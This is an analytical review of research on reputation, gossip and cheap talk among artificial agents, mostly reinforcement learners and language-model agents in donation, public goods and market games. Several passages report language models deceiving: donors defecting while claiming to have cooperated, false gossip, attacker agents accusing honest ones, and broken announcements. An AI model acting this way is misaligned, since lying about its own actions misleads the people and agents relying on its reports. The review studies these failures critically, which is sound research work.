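The researchers then simulated populations of 50 in which agents tended to imitate others that earned more, with b set to five times c. Those four rules almost disappeared, each accounting for less than 1 percent of play. Judging accounted for half, but its followers always defected. Only consistent standing did well, at 89 percent. Under this rule, a good agent is judged bad for helping a bad one, but two bad agents are expected to help each other and can regain good reputations by doing so. Average cooperation still rarely exceeded 65 percent, because new errors accumulated before agents had resolved earlier disagreements.

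### Repairing disagreements

Agents could avoid these disagreements by sharing their judgements, through gossip or a common record. When everyone uses consistent standing and one shared observer misreads 5 percent of acts, about 95 percent of moves are cooperative. Cooperation falls below 70 percent when agents judge privately and the error rate exceeds 5 percent, even if they see every game. But every agent has to accept the common record, including its mistakes, and whoever keeps it could sell good reputations.

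Graded scores keep opinions private but make each error matter less. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of agents, but has them score each other on a scale such as −5 to 5. An approved act adds one point, a condemned act subtracts one, and an agent counts as good if its score is at least 0. Four of the leading eight sustained well over 75 percent cooperation even when observers misread 10 percent of acts. Agents were also more likely to recover from a single disagreement, and did so in fewer steps.

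But a cheat can exploit the same tolerance. An agent with a score of 5 can refuse five good recipients in a row before its next refusal makes it bad. If nobody misreads its acts, it can also refuse every second recipient forever, with its score moving between 0 and 1. In the running example, it would average 2.5 when honest agents average 2. This would not work if a refusal subtracted more than a good act adds, but each misreading would then do more harm. Schmid and colleagues also assume that all agents use the same scale and threshold, which agents from different developers might not.

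Observers can instead forgive some refusals at random. If they overlook a share g of them, a good reputation is worth only (1 − g)qb, so helping pays if

g < 1 − c/(qb).

When every donor knows the recipient's reputation, g can be as high as 2/3, the same limit as for generous tit for tat. When donors know it only half the time, the limit falls to 1/3. The limit on forgiveness is therefore lowest in markets with poor information, where mistakes are likely to be common.

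### Judging behaviour in groups

In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing in protest against a free-rider looks like a free-rider itself. Reputation can distinguish the two, but only if observers know how to judge an agent whose group contains both good and bad members.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, searched for assessment rules that work in three-player public goods games. A player's choice depends on its own reputation and on how many of its co-players have good reputations. The assessment of the player depends on both of these and on the choice itself. That gives 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy. The researchers counted a combination as stable if no rare alternative strategy could earn as much as the established one. Each type of error had a 2 percent chance of occurring.

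With a multiplier of 2, 656 cooperative combinations were stable. With a multiplier of 1.1, only 128 were, and they also sustained the most cooperation, capturing over 90 percent of the available gains. All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt":

- Observers approve of contributing when both co-players are good, and condemn withholding.
- They approve when a good player withholds because exactly one co-player is bad.

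The other seven entries in the assessment rule can take any value, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations. How players treat two bad co-players doesn't matter, because free-riders are rare at first and almost never share a group. To stop free-riding from spreading, players have to respond to a single free-rider.

This principle is harsh because the other good player also misses out. The losses would grow with group size. If 5 percent of agents had bad reputations, a player would find only good co-players in 90 percent of groups of three but in 38 percent of groups of twenty. Wei and colleagues tested groups of three and four, and the principle held in both.

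In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations can leave a population stuck with almost everyone in bad reputation. They make it hard for bad players to recover when good ones are rare, so the population gets stuck if the share of good reputations falls below a tipping point. In pairs, that share always returns to the same level under a given rule. The tipping point appeared only when observers mistakenly gave bad reputations much more often than they mistakenly gave good ones, since an undeserved good reputation can start a recovery. Wei and colleagues call the principle "necessary and sufficient" for cooperation in their abstract, but they concede in their discussion that it isn't sufficient. It also isn't strictly necessary at a multiplier of 2, where hundreds of other combinations were stable with less cooperation. All these results assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each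 player, and private disagreement could make matters worse.

Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-player game. They gave the two actions neutral labels and repeated each case 50 times. Given only the rules and reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much as image scoring does. The researchers then added either a summary of the leading eight or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. Both additions made the models approve of withholding more often, especially when both co-players were bad. But when exactly one was bad, the models approved of a good player's withholding in only a minority of cases.

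If models with these views assigned reputations in a market, an agent that refused to contribute alongside a free-rider would risk its own reputation. The models' judgments are understandable, since withholding also hurts an innocent player, and Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people accept justified punishment. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may judge these cases differently. Wei and colleagues asked only whether each act was acceptable, and did not test how a population would behave if the models judged its members.

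## Can artificial agents build and use reputations themselves?

In the last section's models, theorists supplied the assessment rule and the agents followed it. Agents that run a reputation system themselves must also learn how to judge what others do and how to act on reputations, including their own. If they rely on reports of acts they didn't see, those reporting need a reason to be truthful. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, just as a seller can respond well to its own ratings but rate others unreliably.

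### Acting on a reputation that already exists

Early experiments left only the first task to the learners. In 2021, Anastassacos, García and colleagues gave Q-learners public reputation labels in a donation game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), cooperation didn't arise from scratch, and the 2021 team had to add agents with fixed strategies to the population or give the learners a bonus.

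The trouble is that a good label is worth nothing until donors respond to it, and donors have no reason to respond to labels that don't yet affect anyone's behaviour. The bonus gets around this by changing the game. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner's reward as

αr + (1 − α)S,

where r is its actual payoff and S is what it would have earned if its partner had used the same strategy. With b = 3 and c = 1, S is 2 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Cooperating then beats defecting whenever α is below 2/3, even in a single round between agents with no reputations at all.

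Smit and Santos (2024) also fixed the assessment rule in advance and showed that such rules can lead learners to act fairly as well as cooperate.

Even when a population already has a working norm, a newcomer may struggle to learn it. Suppose a newcomer, A, helps B, B gives A a good rating, and C later sees the rating and helps A. A's reward comes late, from an agent it may never have met, and is mixed with the results of A's other actions. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to pick out the effect of helping B from many noisy games.

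Lin and colleagues calculate it instead. In their game, a donor contributes any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then adds a score between 0 and 1 to the donor's record. Their learner watches public behaviour and fits a model of how others score contributions and how they respond to records. It then traces the effect of its own contribution through that model. If contributing one more unit improves A's record by g, and each unit of improvement raises the next donor's contribution by h, A's gain per unit is

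bgh − c.

With g = 0.8 and h = 0.5, A gets back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for each unit it gives up, so it contributes more. For A to gain, the product gh has to exceed c/b, the same threshold that a tit for tat player's partner faces. The full method, called the reciprocity gradient, adds up such effects over all later games, both for A's contributions and for the scores that A gives to others.

Lin and colleagues placed one learner in populations that already followed graded versions of simple standing or stern judging. The learner reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark, as much as when it had direct access to the other agents' policies. In every setting where a good policy had to vary its response, agents trained with three standard learning methods ended up giving the same response whatever they observed, as did agents trained with LR2, a method that uses reputation to adjust rewards.

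That is strong evidence that tracing an action's effects through other agents' responses solves a real problem. But the population's norm was in place before the learner arrived and stayed fixed while it learned. If everyone started without a norm, g and h would be near zero, and the same calculation would lead each agent to stop contributing.

### Learning how to judge

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed LR2 so that agents could also learn how to judge one another. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each made the same move against all four of its neighbours. One neural network chose the agent's move based on its own and its neighbours' reputations. Another gave each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation, P, was a running average of the scores it received.

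LR2 uses this reputation to rescale the payoff r from which an agent learns:

r[β + (1 − β)P].

If β is one half, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from only half its payoff. Suppose cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, with b = 3 and c = 1. An agent with k cooperators among its four neighbours then learns from a payoff of 3k − 4 if it cooperates and 1.5k if it defects, so cooperating is better when at least three neighbours cooperate. The rescaling turns the dilemma into something like the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is better if enough others do it. This helps explain why cooperators in the simulations survived in clusters and then spread.

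After its neighbours have adjusted their behaviour, an agent compares what it earned from each of them with its average and updates its judging network towards scores that led to better treatment. The printed formula sums all four differences from the average, which always gives zero, so the program presumably handles each neighbour separately. A penalty discourages agents from scoring a neighbour differently from how others score it. A small penalty worked best, and cooperation in the hardest dilemma was lowest when the penalty had the same weight as reward.

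Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw reputations but learned from their true payoffs, and with agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves. Two of their prisoner's dilemmas are equivalent to donation games, both easier than the running example. Cooperation rates after training were:

| | b = 11c | b ≈ 4.3c |
|---|---|---|
| **Past moves only** | 0% | 0% |
| **Reputations, true payoffs** | 95% | 0% |
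| **LR2** | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is the better guide to how self-interested agents would behave. LR2 rescales the reward an agent learns from, but the owner of an agent that cheats still collects the full payoff. An owner could therefore switch off the rescaling and let the agent exploit its neighbours. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether the other agents would learn to shut such an agent out.

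Song and colleagues object that LR2 can also discourage cooperation. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses c, and it learns from the whole loss if its reputation is good but only part of it if its reputation is bad. Their own method, COOPER, leaves payoffs alone. Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent, and in each round it does the following:

1. It combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network.
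2. It chooses a move, based on its opinion of its current partner and an estimate of its own standing.
3. It revises its opinion of that partner, using their last two games together.

The same reward trains all three steps. If a different opinion would have led to a more profitable move, training adjusts how the agent forms opinions. Nobody tells the agents that 1 means good, but the designers do add a term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours'. Agents also always share their real opinions.

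One COOPER agent was placed among nine programmed agents that defected on anyone without a good enough reputation. It learned to cooperate until it had earned one. In a mixed population, it cooperated a little less with agents that would have cooperated anyway. Ten COOPER agents trained together also learned to cooperate, while agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, ended up defecting. Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues stopped agents from sharing opinions, and never emerged when they removed the step in which agents learn from their own games.

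The norm that emerged is peculiar, though. In a fully connected network, agents tended to defect on partners with whom they had just cooperated. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, agents with few connections always cooperated, except that they sometimes defected after mutual cooperation. Read literally, this means such an agent would keep helping a partner that always defected, whereas under the leading eight it would refuse. High cooperation among the trained agents therefore doesn't show that they had learned a norm that could keep out cheats, and Song and colleagues didn't test this by introducing cheats.

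It is also unclear how much of this cooperation came from reputation. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so if all ten agents played at every step, as the published algorithm implies, each pair met five or six times. The agents could have cooperated partly by responding to their own past games with each other.

### How far should opinions travel?

COOPER's social network stays the same throughout training. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) lets the network change and varies how far opinions spread. Agents judge what they see by a fixed rule, then replace each opinion with the average opinion among agents within a certain distance. They learn from their payoff plus their current reputation, which lies between −1 and 1.

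In a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in groups of five that changed every round. Agents with reputations cooperated about 95 percent of the time, however far opinions spread, while agents without reputations defected. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because the agents soon met most of the population. The reward may be another reason. An agent gains 1 per round by defecting, but a lasting change from the best reputation to the worst lowers its learning signal by 2 per round, so it has reason to cooperate even if nobody responds to reputations.

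Gossip mattered more in Harvest, the game in which overpicked apple patches never recover. The ten agents could also fire a beam that put another agent out of play for a while. By the end of training, each agent collected more than 110 apples per episode with reputations and about 50 without them. Agents picked more sustainably when opinions travelled further, and sharing opinions also made results more consistent between training runs. But when everyone heard every opinion, rewards were less equal. Wu and Silva's explanation is that others would then put an agent with a bad reputation out of play wherever it went, which made recovery difficult.

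Wu and Silva assume that all reports are honest. Averaging is a reasonable way to settle honest disagreements, but it would be a poor defence against a determined liar. Suppose 14 agents share their opinions of A. Thirteen are honest and start at 1, and the liar always reports −1. The first round lowers the honest agents' opinion only to 0.86, but if they keep averaging and nobody sees A act, it turns negative in the tenth round.

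### Gossip in words

Language-model agents can say what happened and why it matters, instead of passing on a number. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions are enough to sustain cooperation between agents that never meet twice. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient publishes a message about the donor after each donation game, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read all earlier messages.

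Nine copies of the same model played 36 games, just enough for every pair to meet once. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-run payoff in a game that would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99. They tested eight models, with five runs each. In other versions, recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, with or without an agreement that 1 meant approval. The cooperation rates, in percent, were:

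| | No messages | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Written gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking** | 0 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0 | 10 | 81 | 94 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8 | 26 | 47 | 60 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking** | 0 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| **o4-mini** | 0 | 20 | 99 | 98 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0 | 3 | 56 | 73 |
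| **Qwen3-235B** | 0 | 19 | 36 | 69 |
| **Average** | 6 | 43 | 77 | 86 |

Public messages clearly raised cooperation from almost none to a great deal. The evidence that those messages need to be in written language is weaker. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a 0 or 1 can't fully replace written gossip, because four models cooperated less with the signal even when its meaning was agreed. But with only five runs per model, none of those four differences is much larger than its standard error. Agreeing on what the signal meant raised average cooperation from 43 to 77 percent, most of the way to the level reached with written gossip. Written gossip needs no such agreement because the models had already learned what praise and criticism mean, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the cooperation.

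The prompts also helped. They included instructions for recipients to review the donor's record and judge whether it was trustworthy, and an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing the equilibrium explanation made little difference to most models, but Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell from 73 to 46 percent, and from 70 to 14 percent in a version where both partners chose at the same time.

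### Is defection inevitable without gossip?

Zhu and colleagues claim to prove that without public messages, universal defection is the only equilibrium of their game, however patient the agents are. They argue that if A refuses to help B, only B knows, and B never meets A again, so the refusal can't affect A's future.

It is false in general that private information allows only defection. If A refuses to help B, B can refuse to help others, and the refusals can spread until they reach A's next partner. In Kandori's and Ellison's equilibria, the threat of this contagion sustains cooperation even though agents see only their own games.

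It is probably true of the game Zhu and colleagues define, but for a different reason. Agents that play forever without meeting anyone twice need an unlimited supply of partners. If matching is random in an unlimited population, a chain of refusals almost never gets back to the agent that started it. The experiment couldn't meet that condition, because its nine agents run out of new partners after 36 games. The zeros in the first column show that most models didn't cooperate without messages, but some strategy might still have made cooperation worthwhile in a lasting community.

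### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Earlier work had suggested that language models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues argue that these models cooperate when it benefits them. In their classification, the first four models in the table are chat models and the last four are reasoning models. With gossip, average cooperation was 87 percent for the chat models and 85 percent for the reasoning models.

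The difference appeared when agents gained more by not cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.1, a future benefit of 5 is worth 0.5 one round earlier, less than what the agent gives up by helping. GPT-4o mini still cooperated every time, while o4-mini did so 1 percent of the time. In the version where both partners chose at the same time and knew when the game would end, GPT-4o mini cooperated 84 percent of the time with gossip, and no reasoning model exceeded 5 percent.

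DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest comparison because it ran both with and without thinking. At discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, it cooperated 0, 80 and 100 percent of the time with thinking, and 27, 90 and 94 percent without. Kimi-K2 fits the pattern less well, with 52 percent cooperation at 0.1. Its classification is also doubtful because it ran, like Qwen3-235B, in its "Instruct" version, a label that usually means a model answers without extended reasoning.

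A model that responds to incentives is easier to deter from cheating, but it stops cooperating as soon as the reputation system stops working. GPT-4o mini helps unconditionally, so it would keep helping if the system failed, but this also makes it easy to exploit.

### Reviews in a market

Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the trading agents in the running example. Making a high-quality product costs a seller 1, and a low-quality one costs nothing. Buyers choose a seller and buy either a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1. Quality matters more to them if they buy the customised product.

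When buyers could publish reviews, the share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 percent with DeepSeek-V3.1 thinking, and from 0 to 80 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. Buyers earned more with all eight models, but sellers earned more with only four. Kimi-K2's sellers raised their share of high-quality products from 26 to 99 percent, yet their average profit fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round because most of their buyers still chose the standard product, whose price only just covers the cost of high quality.

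### Who has a reason to tell the truth?

Zhu and colleagues show theoretically that truthful gossip can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least c/b. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients report every act truthfully, and donors refuse to help anyone ever reported for defecting.

But this strategy has the same flaw as image scoring. A donor that refuses to help a reported cheat ruins its own record, so the threat of refusal isn't credible. Judging donors by simple standing would fix the argument.

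Even in the repaired version, recipients gain nothing by being honest. A recipient never meets the donor again, so its payoff is the same whatever it reports, and lying is as much a best reply as telling the truth. A cheat could therefore buy a good report with a trivial bribe, and a seller that competes with the donor would gain by inventing a bad one. The reciprocity gradient would find such opportunities because it adjusts an agent's scores of others to raise that agent's own reward.

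The language models sometimes published false reports without being bribed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3-235B condemned a cooperator for defecting and urged others to refuse it. Cooperation was fairly high despite these errors.

Zhu and colleagues then added attackers. In one test, an attacker always defected and published nothing, and the other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another, two attackers always defected, praised each other, and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers.

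The researchers say the models check public reports against their own experience. This defence is limited when partners never meet twice. An honest agent can recognise a false report about its own behaviour and then distrust whoever wrote it, but it can check an accusation against a stranger only by comparing it with other agents' reports. Honest agents can easily outvote two liars this way, but the defence could fail if liars wrote most of the reports about an agent.

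The most revealing test let donors publish their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's report:

| | Cooperation, recipient reports only | Cooperation, both report | Donor's account true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking** | 94% | 73% | 88% |
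| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues reasonably say that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models, but average cooperation fell from 86 to 58 percent, and cooperation collapsed in three models. The high honesty scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always cooperates has nothing to lie about. Llama 4 Maverick's figures are what we would expect if it told the truth when it helped and lied whenever it didn't.

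These models didn't get more help by lying, and Qwen3-235B's agents all ended up with nothing. One Qwen3-235B donor explained that it expected the recipient to report its defection truthfully, but that later agents might not know which of the two conflicting reports to believe, so it defected and claimed that it had cooperated.

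## Does communication make cooperation more reliable?

When Zhu and colleagues let donors describe what they had done, some lied. Agents can also announce what they plan to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk if, unlike the contract in the first section, they bind no one and don't change any payoffs.

### Why a promise should fail in a single round

Suppose agents A and B will trade once, cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives its partner b = 3, and A can promise beforehand to disclose any flaws. If B cooperates only if A promises, promising raises A's payoff by 3, whether A keeps the promise (from −1 to 2) or breaks it (from 0 to 3). Honest and dishonest agents therefore have the same reason to promise, so B can't tell from the promise which kind it has met.

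In a one-shot dilemma, a player does best by defecting even if it can verify the other's promise to cooperate. Theory therefore predicts that agents will ignore each other's messages and defect. But Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) note in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* that in laboratory experiments with people, cheap talk raises cooperation at first, though the effect fades unless the players interact repeatedly.

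### Choosing between equilibria

Messages can help more when players need to settle on one of several equilibria. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Otherwise, those who hunt stag get nothing and those who hunt hare get 3. A player that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. The others can therefore believe a player that announces "stag".

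In a stag hunt played by Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, the rate of hunting stag rose from zero without messages to 96.7 percent when each model could broadcast a single word before moving. In groups of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2 to 100 percent.

A repeated donation game poses a similar choice. At δ = 0.8, tit for tat does better than permanent defection once the partner has more than a one in eight chance of playing it too (see the section on groups), so a promise could start cooperation even if the partner only half believes it. The promise is weaker evidence of what an agent will do than saying "stag" is, because a permanent defector also gains by making it. But if the partner believes the promise and plays tit for tat, the agent that made it earns 10 over the whole relationship by keeping its word and only 3 by always defecting.

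Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, where players could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. With messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of what players had, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Without any punishment, those contributions would have given each player an average of about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them. Punishment therefore lowered the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. If no one had contributed or punished, each player would have finished with 200.

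The researchers suggest that agents signalling cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages brought contributions to 100 percent. In a group of four, however, that multiplier returns each token in full to the player who contributed it, so there is no dilemma.

The study mainly compares messages with a curriculum, in which agents first play a series of simpler games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the agents to read before the next one. Agents that went through the full curriculum earned 27.4 percent less in the public goods game with punishment than agents that went straight to it. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple messages may be more reliable for coordination problems. The Stag Hunt results support that conclusion, but messages lowered payoffs by 31 percent in the public goods game with punishment, where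 the curriculum was tested.

The lessons seem to have done more harm than the games. Agents that read the strategic lessons averaged 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for agents with no curriculum and 251.1 for agents that played the same series of games but read only neutral advice. The series began with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting is rational, and many agents assumed it was also rational in the longer game.

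### A password that anyone can copy

A promise can also help cooperators recognise one another, as long as defectors don't make it too. In the donation game that Song, Ogbo and colleagues analysed, each player either announces that it will cooperate or stays silent, and then decides whether to cooperate. A strategy specifies whether to announce, whether to cooperate with a player that announces, and whether to cooperate with one that stays silent. These three yes-or-no choices give eight strategies.

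Three of them show why the password fails. With b = 3 and c = 1, the strategy on the left earns:

| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a false promiser | Against a silent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** (announces, cooperates only with announcers) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **False promiser** (announces, always defects) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Silent defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among silent defectors, conditional cooperators lose nothing and earn 2 whenever they meet each other, so they spread. A defector who falsely announces cooperation then earns 3 from each of them, so false promisers spread until everyone announces and nobody cooperates, and the announcement no longer signals cooperation. If announcing falsely takes any effort, silent defectors now do slightly better than false promisers, and the cycle can start again.

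In the full model, all eight strategies incur a reasoning cost except silent defection and announcing and always cooperating. When anyone could meet anyone, defection prevailed. The researchers then placed 40,000 players on a grid, where each played against its four neighbours and imitated successful ones. Cooperation was high as long as b was at least about 4.3 times c and the reasoning cost was at most a quarter of the gain from mutual cooperation. The running example falls outside that range because b is only three times c.

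Earlier work by some of the same researchers had considered only four of the strategies, and with those alone cooperation faded once b fell below about 7.7 times c. One of the missing strategies, which they call suspicious cooperation, never announces and cooperates only with players who are also silent. Silence is its password. When b was 51 times c and reasoning was fairly cheap, it was part of a cycle of four:

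1. Conditional cooperators displaced silent defectors.
2. Unconditional cooperators displaced conditional ones, because they saved the reasoning cost.
3. Suspicious cooperators exploited the unconditional cooperators, who always announce.
4. Silent defectors exploited the suspicious cooperators, whose password they already used.

No strategy stayed dominant permanently, so cooperators repeatedly recovered. When b was six times c, false promisers were dominant for part of the cycle, and cooperation dropped sharply when the payoff penalty for reasoning was 0.1 of the gain from mutual cooperation. At 0.18, the penalty was too large for false promising to succeed, and cooperation recovered.

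That recovery depends on the questionable assumption that making false promises lowers an agent's payoff. A false promiser ignores what its partner announces and always defects, which takes no more thought than defecting silently, and a program could make the promise with one fixed sentence. If false promises did not lower payoffs, silent defectors would no longer have an advantage over false promisers, and the cycle would lose the step in which silent defectors replace them.

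Players in these simulations very rarely tried a strategy at random. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied how often players did this in the same game in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*. On three kinds of network, average cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random, because the new strategies broke up settled groups of defectors. When any player could meet any other, random exploration barely helped.

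### Broken promises and changed plans

A promise is false if the agent making it already intends to break it. An agent may also promise sincerely, then change its plan after learning something new. An observer who compares only words and moves cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' public announcements with their actual moves in six one-shot games with three to five players. The prompt gave each model its own announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its move. On average, the move contradicted the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

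The researchers covered every possible announcement equally, so an agent that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five sixths of the time in the three with six, which averages 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini contradicted its announcements at exactly that rate in groups of every size. The overall average is only ten points lower, so the announcements had some influence on the models, but not much.

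Broken announcements mean different things in different games. In the public goods game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B contradicted about 83 percent of their announcements, the same rate as an agent that never contributes, while Qwen3-30B contradicted none. Whenever any of the nine models broke an announcement in this game, it contributed less than it had announced.

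In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. Choosing 5 would earn it −4, while choosing 2 would earn it 2 without lowering anyone else's payoff. GPT-5 also contradicted 83 percent of its announcements in this game, and every one of those changes raised its own payoff without hurting the group. These are changes of plan, but they count towards the 56.6 percent just as free-riding does.

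Strictly speaking, the models made no false promises, because Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements for them to give every model the same opportunities. They argue that models willing to break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. That is plausible for a model that never contributes, but such a model might instead have chosen to make no announcement, or to announce a contribution of zero.

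The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers interpret this as unreflective pursuit of payoffs more than deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model that never made the promise has little reason to discuss it.

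### Messages between partners who meet again

In a repeated game, a promise can make a later defection easier to recognize. If players can contribute anything from 0 to 20 tokens, it isn't obvious how small a contribution must be to count as a defection. Once everyone has promised 20, a contribution of 12 is clearly a breach, and the others can respond in later rounds.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether messages make repeated play steadier. Pairs of small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) played four games for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half the runs, each agent sent one sentence before every move. The researchers ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, story and message condition.

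Across all games, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose as well:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 44% | 91% |
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | 48% | 76% |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 70% | 80% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 72% | 82% |
| **Average** | 59% | 82% |

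The largest gains came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, over 80 percent of their agents in the prisoner's dilemma switched moves every round. They did the same in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, and usually both partners switched together. Reciprocity can't explain that pattern. These models may have avoided repeating their last answer, and the messages stopped this. The gains of about ten points for Falcon and Gemma are probably a better guide to what messages add for agents that don't switch constantly.

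Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of messages mattered by replaying decisions with the latest message altered and calculating how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences, such as "Seven is odd", lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Qwen was therefore responding to what its partner wrote. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered the likelihood about as much as a real message did (4.8 and 4.4 points). For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, although messages had greatly steadied its play over whole games. Earlier messages, or the record of moves that followed them, may explain the steadier play.

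The effect of a message on the models also depended on the partner's last move. After a partner had cooperated, Gemma was 11.9 points more likely to switch if the message was selfish than if it was cooperative. After a partner had defected, it was 24.3 points less likely to switch if the message was selfish. Messages that matched the partner's behaviour led to steadier play. However, Lorè and colleagues measured steadiness, not whether agents kept their promises.

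### Who hears the promise

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, varied who could hear. Five copies of the same model played a 20-round public goods game. Each had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.32 to every player. Agents could send no messages, a public message to everyone, a private message to one other agent, or both. The average contributions were:

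| | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 10.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 9.7 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 5.6 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| **Grok 3** | 0.4 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| **Qwen Plus** | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| **Average** | 5.9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| **Contributed anything** | 59% | 70% | 92% | 92% |

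In the last row, the researchers count any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude always cooperated by that measure, but it gave half its tokens when there were no messages and all of them when messages were public.

Seyedin and colleagues say that private messages can be worse than none, because they allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. They base this on Gemini's results, in which it cooperated 55.5 percent of the time without messages and 31.5 percent with private ones. But in another experiment with the same no-message rules, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's rate differed by 33 points between the two experiments. With at most five runs per condition, Gemini's drop could be due to chance.

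The advantage of public over private messages is larger and appears in all six models. The number of listeners may explain it better than secrecy does. A public message reaches four agents and a private one reaches only one, so private messages are a slow way for five agents to agree. If secret deals did serious damage, adding a private channel to a public one should have lowered contributions, but on average it didn't.

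Agents didn't always keep their public promises. Qwen Plus gave substantially less or more than it had indicated after 33.5 percent of its promises when messages were public, and after 20.3 percent when agents had both channels. Some of the statements counted as promises may not have been promises, since the scoring treated a general statement in favour of cooperation as a pledge of about 17.5 tokens. Under the game's rules, ordinary players see only the group's total. If five agents promise 20 tokens each and the total is 85, these players know somebody fell short but not who.

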